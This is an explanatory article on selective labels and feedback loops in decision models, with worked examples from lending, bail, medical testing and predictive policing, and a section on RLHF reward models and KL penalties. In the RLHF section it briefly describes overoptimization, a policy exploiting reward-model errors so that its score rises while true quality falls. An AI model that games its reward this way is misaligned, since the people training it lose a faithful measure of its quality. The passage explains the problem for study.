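# Selective labels and feedback loops: training on data shaped by a model's past decisions

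## How a model's past decisions enter its next training set

When an organization uses a machine-learning model to make decisions, those decisions often shape the data on which it later retrains the model. Researchers study this problem under two names. With *selective labels*, an outcome is recorded only if an earlier decision went one way. For example, a bank learns whether a customer repays a loan only if it grants the loan. In *performative prediction*, using the model changes the people or events it predicts. Researchers developed both ideas for decisions about people, such as those in lending and criminal justice, but the ideas may also apply to language models, which developers train partly on people's judgments of text the models produced.

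Suppose a lender keeps a file on every applicant. The file holds the applicant's *features*, the facts available at the time of the application, such as income, past payments and credit score. If the lender grants the loan, it later adds a *label*, the outcome the model is meant to predict, which here is whether the borrower repaid. The model uses the features to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay. A *policy* is a rule that turns this estimate into a *decision* to grant or refuse the loan. The simplest policy is a threshold, such as granting the loan whenever the estimated chance of repayment is at least 80%. Once a year the lender adds the loans whose outcomes it now knows to its data and fits the model again. This *retraining* produces the model that guides the next year's decisions.

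In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) treat a decision-making system as a loop in which the final decision affects an earlier part. They reviewed 24 papers, many of them on algorithmic fairness, and sorted the loops they found into five types by the part affected. They note that a lending decision can set off all five. The five types can affect the lender's data in three ways: the lender may lack labels for some applicants, different people may apply, or the same people may behave differently.

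### Three ways a lender's decisions change its data

The selection of labels is the most direct of these effects, since the lender records repayment only for accepted applicants. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the lender accepts 600, and 60 of those default. The default rate in the lender's records is 10%. If 160 of the 400 rejected applicants would also have defaulted, the rate among all applicants would be 22%, but the lender could not learn this from its records. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes a common response in credit scoring, the "known good-bad" approach, which treats the accepted applicants as if they were the whole population.

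The gap can be large. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data on small loans that the company Monedo issued in Spain. Among the loans Monedo accepted in the ordinary way, 39% went bad, meaning the borrower was delinquent for at least three consecutive months. Monedo had also approved 1,967 applications at random, including many it would normally have rejected, and 66% of these went bad. Criminal courts face the same kind of gap, because nobody sees whether a defendant held in jail would have returned for trial.

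Selection determines which of the 1,000 applicants' outcomes the lender records, but it doesn't change the applicants or their prospects.

A lender's decisions can also change who applies. People who resemble last year's rejected applicants may expect a refusal and stay away. Suppose that 200 of them stay away in the invented example, and that they are as risky as the rejected group as a whole. Of the remaining 800 applicants, 17.5% would default if they all received loans. The pool is now safer, even though no individual is more likely to repay than before.

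Pagan and colleagues simulated how recommendations change who uses an online platform. The platform started with 1,000 users in two groups, one of which was on average less interested in the recommended item. Users who received no recommendation left, and each newcomer was more likely to come from whichever group was larger. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had shrunk from 504 users to 89. This result depends heavily on the assumption about newcomers, so it shows that a group can nearly vanish from the data, but not how often this happens.

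Finally, the model may change borrowers' finances or behavior. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) gives the standard example. A bank charges an applicant a high interest rate because it estimates that they are likely to default, and the high rate makes default even more likely. In the invented case, suppose the same 1,000 people apply and the same 600 receive loans, but 150 of the borrowers pay a higher rate and 15 more default as a result. The recorded default rate is then 12.5% instead of 10%. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes the opposite effect, in which a model with lower risk estimates could lead to cheaper loans, which some people who had looked risky would then manage to repay.

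Applicants may also respond to the model deliberately, by changing their payment patterns or opening several credit lines to improve their features, without becoming any more able to repay. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, regard this as a harder problem than the effect of interest rates. A lender sets the rate itself and can record it, so it could perhaps deal with that effect by making its predictions conditional on the rate. It has no comparable record of what applicants did to improve their features.

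If the lender could look up whether each rejected applicant would have repaid, it would completely solve the selection problem. The lender would still learn nothing about people who never applied, and its data would still include the extra defaults among borrowers who paid the higher rate. Those defaults are recorded correctly, but they would not have happened under a different model.

A real lender may face all of this at once, and it cannot identify the cause just from seeing its default rate rise from 10% to 12.5%. Pagan and colleagues call performative prediction an umbrella term because any of their five loops can shift the data. Using the term therefore makes it easy to confuse a change in who applies with a change in how borrowers behave.

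### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far, and it produces a response by drawing one token after another. For any prompt x, it therefore defines a probability distribution π(y | x) over whole responses y, called the model's policy. The policy has the same role as the lender's approval rule, but it picks from an enormous number of possible responses, while the lender has only two options.

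For many prompts, nobody can write down a formula for how good a response is. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has people compare responses instead. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions, using examples of good answers. They then collect comparisons and use them to fit a *reward model*, which scores any response. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that score well.

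A comparison starts with one prompt and two responses, which developers usually sample from the model they are training or a closely related one. A rater reads both responses and picks the better one, and this choice is the label. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset, where the prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One response is just "Jacob Zuma". The other gives Cyril Ramaphosa's name and includes advice to check a recent source. The rater preferred the second response.

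To turn such choices into scores, developers mostly rely on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has some underlying strength p, and that a rater prefers response a to response b with probability p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). If one writes each strength as e^r, where r is a score that may be positive or negative, this becomes

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

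Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response whose score is one point higher wins about 73% of the time, and one whose score is two points higher wins about 88% of the time. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so a single score has no meaning on its own, and adding ten points to every score would leave the predictions unchanged.

Developers usually build the reward model by replacing a language model's final layer with one that outputs a single number, the response's score r. They train it to minimize the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. If the model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, this loss is about 0.13. If it scores the chosen response two points below, the loss is about 2.13, and training raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. Liu and colleagues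 point out that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, this is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features.

The procedure assumes that there is one stable set of preferences to find. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that if every label is a noisy sample from the same underlying preference, enough labels will average out the noise. If labels also depend on the rater's state at the time, collecting more of them may not help, and the available datasets typically record only the prompt, the responses and the choice, not the rater's state.

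Once developers have a reward model, they can train the language model for a while without human raters. The language model produces responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which set the pattern for later work, used about 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

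Training on the score alone would be risky, because the reward model is only an approximation. The policy could drift toward responses that exploit its errors, so that the score goes on rising while true quality stalls or falls, a failure that researchers call overoptimization. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the policy they started with, π_ref. They look for the policy π that makes the following as large as possible, averaged over prompts:

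average of r(x, y) over responses y drawn from π, minus β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence in this formula is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over responses drawn from π. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. If the starting policy gave a response a tenth of the time and the new policy always gives it, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats. β sets the penalty per nat.

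The exact solution to this objective is a policy that gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β), which reweights the starting policy according to the scores. With β = 1, a one-point advantage in score multiplies a response's odds against another by about 2.7. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000, so even small errors in the reward model can have large effects when the penalty is weak. Training only approximates this solution.

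### Where the three effects could enter RLHF

The lender's model makes the predictions and, through the threshold, determines the decisions. RLHF splits these jobs between the reward model, which predicts what raters will choose, and the policy, which produces the responses. A single pass through the three steps therefore need not form a loop. A loop forms when developers collect new comparisons of the trained policy's responses and use them in the next round of training.

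A small experiment in *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a loop can run even without human raters. The experiment trained a router, a simple model that sends each question to either a fast or a slow mode of a small language model. For each question, the router randomly chose a mode five times, which gave five answers. A fixed rule picked the best answer based on correctness, with a small penalty for length, and the mode that produced it became the label for retraining the router. The questions, the scoring rule and the way each mode answered stayed the same, but the labels still depended on the router, because a router that favors the slow mode produces more slow answers for the rule to choose from. The feedback was weak: near the point where retraining settled down, a small change in the current router changed the retrained one by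 at most about 7% as much. This result doesn't show how strong the feedback is in RLHF, where both the policy and the labels are far more complicated.

In RLHF, selection could enter because raters compare only some of a policy's responses, leaving the others without labels. The cases could also change because each newly trained policy produces different responses, including the "unusual outputs" that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as a source of error in preference data. Raters could also come to judge differently, much as borrowers change their conduct. Lambert lists whether repetitive labeling shifts a person's preferences as one of the field's open questions.

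## Selective labels: outcomes seen only after one decision

The lender recorded a default rate of 10%, but the rate among all applicants was 22%. With a million applicants instead of 1,000, the lender's figure would be more precise but still about 10%.

In the general form of the problem, each case has recorded features X. It may also have *unobservables* U, facts the decision-maker saw and used but that are missing from the data, such as an applicant's manner in an interview. The decision D is 1 if the lender grants the loan and 0 if it doesn't. Every applicant has an outcome Y, which for a rejected applicant is whether they would have repaid, but the data contain Y only when D = 1. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, judge a classifier t, a rule that predicts Y from X, by its error rate on the whole population, P(Y ≠ t(X)).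 As the sample grows, the error rate on the labeled cases approaches P(Y ≠ t(X) | D = 1), which is generally different.

The size of the difference follows from splitting the population in two:

error on all cases − error on labeled cases = P(D = 0) × (error on unlabeled cases − error on labeled cases).

A crude rule that predicts everyone will repay is wrong for 10% of the accepted applicants and 40% of the rejected ones. Because the lender rejected 40% of applicants, the rule's error rate is 0.4 × 30, or 12, percentage points higher among all applicants than among accepted ones. This difference does not depend on sample size. It disappears only if the lender rejects nobody or if the rule happens to be wrong equally often in both groups.

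### Missing at random, missing not at random, and overlap

Whether the lender can repair this depends on why the labels are missing. Suppose it decided using only the recorded features, perhaps with some randomness. Then among applicants with identical features, those it accepted and those it rejected would default equally often. Statisticians call such labels *missing at random*, which is slightly misleading because the decisions may depend heavily on the features. In symbols, Y is independent of D given X. The labeled data still contain too many of the kinds of applicant the lender usually accepts, but the default rate for each kind is right. A flexible enough model can learn these rates, and the lender can correct its averages by giving more weight to the kinds of applicant it rarely accepts.

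Labels are *missing not at random* if the decision still carries information about the outcome among cases with the same X. Imagine 100 applicants with identical files. Half of them make a good impression in an interview, and 10% of that half would default, compared with 40% of the other half. If the loan officer accepts only the first half, the records show a default rate of 10%, when the true rate for all 100 is 25%. Giving some files more weight than others can't help, because all the files are the same. The lender can't detect the problem from its records either, because they would look the same if the labels were missing at random and the true rate were 10%.

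A second condition is *overlap*, which means that every kind of case must have some chance of getting a label. Chen and colleagues write it as P(D = 1 | X, U) > 0. It fails in the interview example because the officer never accepts anyone who made a poor impression. If the officer accepted a few of them, overlap would hold, but the lender would still need a record of the impressions to make use of it.

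Overlap can also fail for the recorded features. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that it often will, because the decision that creates the label is also a prediction of the label. Nobody sees the outcomes of the cases that experts find easiest to turn down. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. A model trained on released defendants will still produce a risk score for them, but only by extrapolating from people charged with other crimes.

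### The New York bail study

Bail decisions, in which a judge either releases a defendant until trial or holds them in jail, became the standard test case. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* points out that a judge's mistakes are visible only after a lenient decision. This may push judges to act more harshly, which would also reduce the number of labels.

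*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) examined about 758,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. Judges had released roughly 74% of the defendants, and about 15% of those released failed to appear in court. The researchers trained a model on some of the released defendants to predict failure to appear from the current charge, criminal record and age, then applied it to defendants outside the training data. Judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

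In one policy simulation, the researchers ranked all defendants by predicted risk and jailed those with the highest risk. This approach could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduce the jail population by up to 41.9% with no more crime. "Crime" here mainly means failure to appear, the risk that judges had to consider under New York law.

The simulation would release some people whom the real judges had jailed, and nobody knows what those people would have done. The researchers filled in their outcomes from released defendants with similar records, which assumes that the labels are missing at random. If judges had jailed some of these people because of something they noticed in court, the simulation would make the model look better than it is.

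### Contraction

Contraction is a technique for comparing models with human decision-makers without filling in missing outcomes. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues developed it in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) to work even when the humans have information that the model lacks, and tried it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. It relies on some judges releasing more people than others.

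Suppose that a court assigns cases to judges at random, and take a lenient and a strict group of judges with 1,000 cases each. The lenient judges release 900 defendants, of whom 180 miss a court date. The strict judges release 800, of whom 144 miss one. The comparison then goes as follows:

1. An analyst trains a model on the outcomes of other released defendants.
2. The analyst uses it to score the 900 people whom the lenient judges released.
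3. On paper, the analyst jails the 100 with the highest scores, which leaves 800 released, as many as under the strict judges.
4. The analyst counts the missed court dates among the remaining 800 and compares the total with the strict judges' 144.

If 60 of the 100 people the model jails on paper had missed a court date, 120 missed dates remain. The model would then have prevented more missed dates than the strict judges did, with the same number of people in jail.

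The lenient judges released all 800 people who stay free in this exercise, so the court recorded what happened and the analyst doesn't have to guess what any jailed defendant would have done. The comparison is also fair to the strict judges, because their figure of 144 already reflects whatever they noticed in the courtroom.

However, contraction can only remove people from the released group. It can't evaluate a release rate above the lenient judges' 90%, and it keeps their 100 jailed defendants in jail, even if the model would have released some of them. The result therefore describes decisions made by a lenient judge and then by the model.

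Contraction also depends on cases being randomly assigned to judges. Suppose the lenient judges handled more minor cases, so that only 135 of their 900 released defendants missed a court date. The analyst could then jail 100 of the 900 at random and still expect only 120 missed dates among the rest. Random selection would appear to beat the strict judges because the strict judges had harder cases. The method also requires judges who are lenient enough and have handled enough cases. If the most lenient judge had decided only 50 cases, a handful of defendants could change the result.

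Kleinberg and colleagues applied contraction to the New York data, where cases were assigned to judges almost at random. Choosing additional people to jail by predicted risk prevented more missed court dates than the stricter judges' choices did. The stricter judges jailed additional people from across the range of predicted risk, rather than simply the next riskiest defendants. The contraction result is better evidence that the model could improve on the judges than the 24.7% figure, which depends partly on outcomes that the researchers filled in.

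The judges were not necessarily mistaken, since they may have had other aims. Kleinberg and colleagues consider whether judges care especially about violent crime or racial inequality. In their simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the gains were possible while racial disparities also fell. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) examines the judges' predictions directly. This is hard because a judge who jails many low-risk people may be bad at judging risk or may mind missed court dates more than other judges do. In a separate paper, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

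### Learning from several decision-makers

Contraction evaluates a model that already exists. Chen and colleagues ask whether differences among judges can also help to train one. A defendant whom one judge jailed might have come before a more lenient judge, who would have released him, producing a label. In causal inference, the assignment to a judge is called an *instrumental variable*, meaning that it affects whether a label appears but has no other connection to the outcome. For this to work, judges must release similar defendants at different rates. Among defendants with the same recorded features, the assignment must also be unrelated to their unobserved characteristics and outcomes.

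With one further assumption, these differences give the exact outcome rate for all defendants with features X, including those in jail. For two groups of judges the formula is

(missed dates per case under lenient judges − missed dates per case under strict judges) / (lenient release rate − strict release rate).

If all the defendants in the invented court had the same recorded features, this would be (18% − 14.4%) / (90% − 80%), or 36%.

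That answer is impossible. The lenient judges jailed only 100 people, so even if all of them would have missed a court date, the rate among all 1,000 defendants would be at most 28%. The further assumption must therefore be false here. It requires that the difference between the judges' release rates be uncorrelated with the defendants' risk across values of U. But if judges can recognize risk at all, the additional people whom lenient judges release will tend to be riskier than average, and the 36% mostly reflects how often those people miss court. Chen and colleagues consider the assumptions needed for an exact answer too strong.

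Without the further assumption, we can still work out a range for the rate. Based on the lenient judges' records, the rate is between 18% and 28%, depending on what the 100 jailed defendants would have done. Based on the strict judges' records, it is between 14.4% and 34.4%. Because defendants were assigned at random, both groups have the same true rate, apart from sampling error, so the rate must lie in both ranges. In this example, the strict judges' records don't narrow the range, and the most useful records come from the judge who jails the fewest people. A judge who released 99% of defendants would leave a range one percentage point wide.

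Chen and colleagues turn both versions into a training method. When they have exact rates, they give more weight to cases where a wrong prediction would reduce accuracy more. A defendant with a 90% chance of missing court therefore counts for more than one with a 55% chance, for whom either prediction would often be wrong. When they have only ranges, they look for the classifier that would do best if the true rates were as unfavorable as the ranges allow.

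### Filling in labels where experts agree

Differences among judges don't help with defendants whom every judge would jail. For these cases, De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the experts' agreement to fill in the missing labels. They first train a model to predict the human decision, which is recorded for every case. They then find the cases where the model estimates a very low chance, below 5% in their experiments, of a decision that would reveal the outcome, and enter the experts' implied prediction as the label. Finally, they train the outcome model on the real and filled-in labels together.

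They tested this on calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. The data contained 83,311 referrals about 47,305 children between 2010 and 2014. Call workers decided which referrals to investigate. The label, recorded only for investigated referrals, was whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years of the call. Filling in labels did not change the model's overall accuracy. There were few referrals that workers almost always turned down, so the method had little to add.

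The researchers then built an artificial version of the data in which workers investigated only the most suspicious referrals and all the others were harmless. A model trained only on the investigated referrals scored many of the harmless ones too high, and training with the filled-in labels corrected this. Tests on the investigated referrals alone did not reveal the problem. The experiment shows that the method can pass experts' knowledge on to a model, but the researchers had designed the data so that the workers were always right not to investigate.

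If the experts share a mistaken belief, the method copies it. Suppose all call workers dismiss reports about a certain kind of family, and they are often wrong. The method then labels these children as safe in both the training and test data, so a model that repeats the mistake would score well. De-Arteaga and colleagues left this problem for later work, though they suggest a use for the method when nobody knows whether the experts are right. If the model of the outcomes and the model of the human decisions disagree about cases that experts confidently turn down, one of them must be wrong. The method also doesn't help with unobservables, since it never fills in labels for cases where experts differ because of something outside the data.

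### Diagnoses that exist only for tested patients

In medicine, a doctor decides whom to test, and often only the test can establish a diagnosis. Some datasets record untested patients as healthy instead of leaving their labels missing, so any who have the disease are labeled incorrectly.

In *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024) note that without further information, anywhere from none to all of the untested patients could have the disease. They narrow that range with outside facts, such as how common the disease is. They studied 54,746 women aged about 45 or younger in the UK Biobank, a large health database. Over ten years, 51% of the women had a mammogram, and 3% of those women were diagnosed with breast cancer. National statistics suggested a rate of 2% among all the women, which implies a rate of roughly 1% among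 those who had no mammogram.

This average does not identify which untested women are at risk, so the researchers also assume that some features affect a woman's chance of being tested only through her risk of cancer. On simulated data, each of the two constraints generally made the model's estimates more precise and more accurate.

Selection can also reverse a model's predictions, as Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) showed in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*. They studied models that use an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart muscle. Some forms of the syndrome produce clear signs on an ECG, but unstable angina may produce none. A definite diagnosis requires catheterization, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart's arteries. Doctors do this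 only for patients they suspect of having the syndrome.

Doctors catheterize few patients whose ECGs look normal, mainly those with another strong reason for concern, such as severe symptoms or a worrying blood test. These patients are often ill, so a normal-looking ECG can go together with disease among catheterized patients. A model trained on them may learn to treat a normal ECG as a sign of danger, even though it is reassuring in the patients doctors did not catheterize.

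The researchers first checked this in a simulation in which 70% of disease cases left no trace on the ECG. Doctors tested 90% of patients who had a warning sign from outside the ECG. They also tested patients without one, from 5% of those with the most normal ECGs to 90% of those with the most abnormal. The disease rates that follow from these settings run in opposite directions:

| | Most normal ECG | Most abnormal ECG |
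|---|---|---|
| Tested patients with disease | about 75% | about 56% |
| Untested patients with disease | about 14% | about 56% |

Schubert and colleagues use AUROC to measure how well a model ranks patients. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the outcome higher than a random patient without it. In the simulation, a model trained on tested patients had an AUROC of 0.378 among untested patients, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Reweighting the tested patients by what their ECGs showed made no difference, because the labels were missing not at random. Including the outside warning sign in the weights as well raised the AUROC to 0.638. A model trained only on disease visible on the ECG ranked patients equally well, but its risk estimates were less accurate.

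They then used data from real patients in a hospital emergency department. They further trained three existing ECG models on catheterized patients to predict whether a patient would have a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. The hospital had 2,157 catheterized patients and 42,671 who had neither catheterization nor a stress test. Among catheterized patients, the models' AUROC was between 0.740 and 0.770. For the untested group, the researchers used major cardiovascular events within 30 days as a stand-in for missed disease, and the models' AUROC was between 0.381 and 0.478. A hospital that evaluated the models only on catheterized patients would have concluded that they worked well.

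In a further test, Schubert and colleagues trained a separate model for each form of the disease on 13,589 patients from Chongqing, China, who had all had their coronary arteries imaged, then applied the models to the emergency department's untested patients. The model for blocked arteries, which often show on an ECG, had an AUROC of 0.709, while the model for unstable angina had an AUROC of 0.310. A major cardiovascular event followed 34.3% of the visits in the lowest tenth of the unstable angina model's scores, compared with 5.7% of those in the highest tenth.

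The real data support the proposed mechanism less firmly than the simulation does. The researchers trained the models to predict a procedure or a diagnosis but judged them on later events, which can have other causes, so the outcome changed as well as the patients. Even among catheterized patients, the unstable angina model tended to give higher scores to those who did not have these events (AUROC 0.402). The change of outcome may therefore explain part of the reversal, and selective testing the rest.

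### Comparing algorithms without the missing labels

Even when nobody can determine an algorithm's true error rate, it may be possible to show that another algorithm is better. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) compare algorithms by their error rates in each of two groups of people and by their fairness, which here means how similar the two groups' rates of favorable decisions are. An algorithm is on the *frontier* if no other algorithm is at least as good on all of these measures and better on at least one.

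To find out whether an existing algorithm could be on the frontier, they fill in every missing label with the algorithm's own decision, which assumes that the algorithm is right wherever nobody can check. If an alternative is still better, it will be better whatever the missing labels are.

Suppose an algorithm would refuse 100 applicants with the same features. Human loan officers had earlier accepted 60 of them, and 55 repaid. Refusing all 100 would mean at least 55 mistakes. Accepting them all would mean at most 45, counting the 5 who defaulted and the 40 who have no labels. Leaving fairness aside, accepting them is therefore better whatever the missing labels would have been. If only 45 of the 60 had repaid, refusing would mean at least 45 mistakes and accepting at most 55, so the better choice would depend on the missing labels.

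When this test rules out the existing algorithm, Liu and colleagues can construct one that makes fewer errors in both groups and is no less fair, whatever the missing labels are. The labels need not be missing at random, so judges or loan officers may have used information that isn't in the data. However, the method needs some labeled cases with each outcome for practically every kind of person in the data, so it can't help with defendants whom no judge releases.

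To estimate the whole frontier exactly, they have to assume that labels are missing at random and that the chance of observing a label never falls below some fixed minimum (strict overlap). Under these assumptions, they can calculate how uncertain the estimated frontier is and test whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. As of October 2026, they were still developing the software and the first applications to real data.

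## Retraining on accepted cases only

A lender that retrains every year on the loans it has granted uses each model to choose the data for the next one. If the lender wrongly accepts a group of applicants, many of them default, and the defaults lower the next model's estimate of the group's chance of repaying. But if it wrongly rejects a group, it makes them no loans, so it gets no new data that could raise the estimate, and the mistake lasts. This can happen even if the same kinds of people apply every year, with the same chance of repaying.

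### How ten loans can shut out a group

Suppose a lender accepts a group only if it estimates that at least 60% of the group's members repay. It knows nothing about a new group, so it makes ten trial loans. In fact 70% of the group would repay, so the lender should accept them. But there is about a 15% chance that five or fewer of the ten borrowers repay. The lender's estimate is then 50% or lower, so it stops lending to the group. Those ten loans remain its only evidence about the group, however often it retrains its model.

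Now suppose a group truly repays only 50% of its loans. The probability that six or more of the first ten borrowers repay is 38%, so the lender is more likely to accept this group by mistake than to reject the better one. But because the lender then keeps lending to the group, its estimate moves towards 50% and it stops, after losing some money.

The lender can still shut out the better group after it passes the first test. If the lender makes ten more loans in the second year and pools all twenty results, the chance that it has shut the group out by then rises from 15% to about 20%. Later years add less, because the average settles near 70%. Starting with 100 loans would help more, because the chance of an estimate below 60% would then be only about 1%.

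Denrell and March named this asymmetry the *hot stove effect* in 2001. Denrell (2024) shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that a milder form remains even if a bad start reduces further sampling without stopping it. In one example, payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner observes two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The learner then takes an ordinary average of all the payoffs it has seen. An early average of +1 shrinks to about 0.17 on average, while an early average of −1 shrinks only to −0.67, because there is less new data to dilute it. Across all learners, the mean of the final averages is −0.14, and 59% of learners end up below zero.

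The lender's bias persists because it no longer observes outcomes for the applicants it rejects, whereas the bias Denrell describes fades as observations accumulate. Some corrections therefore have lenders accept a few applicants at random.

### Simulated lenders

A real model usually estimates repayment from many features at once, so it can apply some of what it learns about one group to another. But this doesn't always get a rejected group approved. In *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023) simulated a lender that retrained over 12 rounds. Each round had 100 new applicants, and rejected applicants could reapply. One group made up 15% of the population, and the researchers removed everyone in this group who had repaid from the initial data. The lender then approved none of the group in any round, whereas a lender that started with representative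 data approved 58.6% of the group.

The lender could not have noticed this from its own records. Its model's AUROC was 0.795 among the applicants it approved but 0.671 in the whole population. The lender with representative data had an AUROC of about 0.78 on both, so its model looked slightly worse on approved applicants than the model that shut out an entire group.

Less drastic errors can have the same result. In another simulation, tightening the approval rule once at the start excluded the group in every later round. Chien and colleagues also give an example in which a group repays 70% of the time, but 40% of its repayments are wrongly recorded as defaults. The group then appears to repay only 42% of the time, so a lender with a 50% cutoff rejects it.

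Retraining on accepted cases can also improve a model. In a simulated credit market with a fixed population, Kozodoi and colleagues found that a model retrained this way improved from round to round as its data grew, but never caught up with a model trained on the outcomes of all applicants. Among the applicants each model ranked as safest, the share of bad loans was on average six percentage points higher for the model trained on accepted cases. The lender would have estimated from its records that about 1.4% of this model's loans would go bad, but the true figure was about 21%. The harm was greater when the lender accepted a smaller share of applicants.

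### A worst case in one round

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses a small example to show how far from the right model this kind of retraining can end up. In the example, Proposition 3.1, every applicant would repay.

Each applicant has one feature, x, which is −1 for 90% of applicants and 1 for the other 10%. The model has one parameter, θ, which must lie between 0 and an upper limit B. An applicant's score is θx, and the predicted chance of repayment is σ(θx), where σ is the logistic function. The lender accepts anyone whose score is at least 0, which means a predicted chance of at least 50%.

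If the lender could see everyone's outcome, it would choose θ to minimize

0.9 × log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 × log(1 + e^(−θ)).

The slope of this loss is σ(θ) − 0.1, which is positive throughout the allowed range, so the loss is smallest at θ = 0. Everyone then has a score of zero and gets a loan.

Suppose instead that the lender starts with any θ above zero and retrains only on accepted cases. Applicants with x = −1 have negative scores, so it rejects them. The remaining applicants all have x = 1 and all repay. On their data the loss is log(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls as θ rises, so after one round of retraining the lender chooses θ = B, the allowed value farthest from the right answer. It rejects the same people in the next round and stays at B.

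With B = 5, the model predicts a 0.7% chance of repayment for the rejected applicants, although all of them would repay. Its average loss is 0.007 on the lender's data but about 4.5 across the population, where the model with θ = 0 has a loss of 0.69. The labels are missing at random because the lender's decision depends only on x. There is no overlap, however, because nobody with x = −1 ever gets a loan.

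The example relies on two restrictions. The model has no intercept, a constant added to every score, so it can't predict that both kinds of applicant are likely to repay. Because θ can't be negative, the model also can't score the larger group higher. Without the second restriction, the best fit to everyone's outcomes would be θ = −2.2, and the lender would accept only the larger group.

Adding an intercept to the model could undo this result. If the intercept had the same upper limit B as the weight, retraining on the accepted applicants would push both up to B. The rejected applicants' score would then be −B + B = 0, which just meets the cutoff. The lender would accept them, see them repay, and go on accepting everyone. The proposition therefore rules out a general guarantee that accept-only retraining stays near the right model, but it is no reason to expect an ordinary lender's error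 to be so large.

Valdrighi and colleagues also ran a lending simulation with an intercept. They measured how far each method ended from the performatively stable model, the one that best fits the data its own use produces. Accept-only retraining ended farther away than their robust retraining, which allows for unfavorable labels among the rejected applicants. Borrowers' credit scores also changed in response to the model, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

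### The urn model of predictive policing

Police forces that plan patrols from past crime records can have a similar problem, because officers discover some crimes only where they patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn. One officer covers two areas, A and B, and the urn holds a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day, the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same color. Ideally, each area's share of patrols would match its share of crime.

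If the two areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and the luck of the early draws. With one ball of each color at the start, every final share is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one of the areas ends up with more than 90% of the patrols.

If the rates differ even slightly, the area with more crime eventually gets all the patrols. If officers have a 10% chance of discovering a crime on a visit to A and an 11% chance in B, B should get 52.4% of patrols, but its share tends towards 100%. This could take an extremely long time. Ignoring early luck, the number of incidents in B grows roughly as the number in A raised to the power of 1.1. By the time officers had recorded a million crimes in A, they would have recorded about four million in B, and A would still get a fifth of the patrols.

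The urn model's errors have a different cause from the lender's. The lender compares repayment rates, which are roughly right for the groups it accepts, whereas the urn model uses counts of discovered incidents. An area with nine times as many patrols as another produces nine times as many discovered incidents, even if both have the same crime rate.

Ensign and colleagues propose a filter that removes some discovered incidents before they enter the data. If officers spend 90% of their days in area A and 10% in area B, the police discard 90% of the incidents discovered in A and 10% of those in B. Area A then contributes 0.9 × 0.1 × its crime rate, and area B contributes 0.1 × 0.9 × its crime rate, so the remaining counts are proportional to the crime rates. The police can do this without changing their forecasting software. In this example, the filter discards 82% of discovered incidents if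 the two crime rates are equal. It also can't correct the data for an area that officers never visit.

Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby. These reports don't need filtering, and they weaken the loop considerably. If they reflect the true crime rates and have the same weight as discovered incidents, the urn model gives B 53.6% of patrols in the long run, close to the correct 52.4%. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports do not remove the error entirely.

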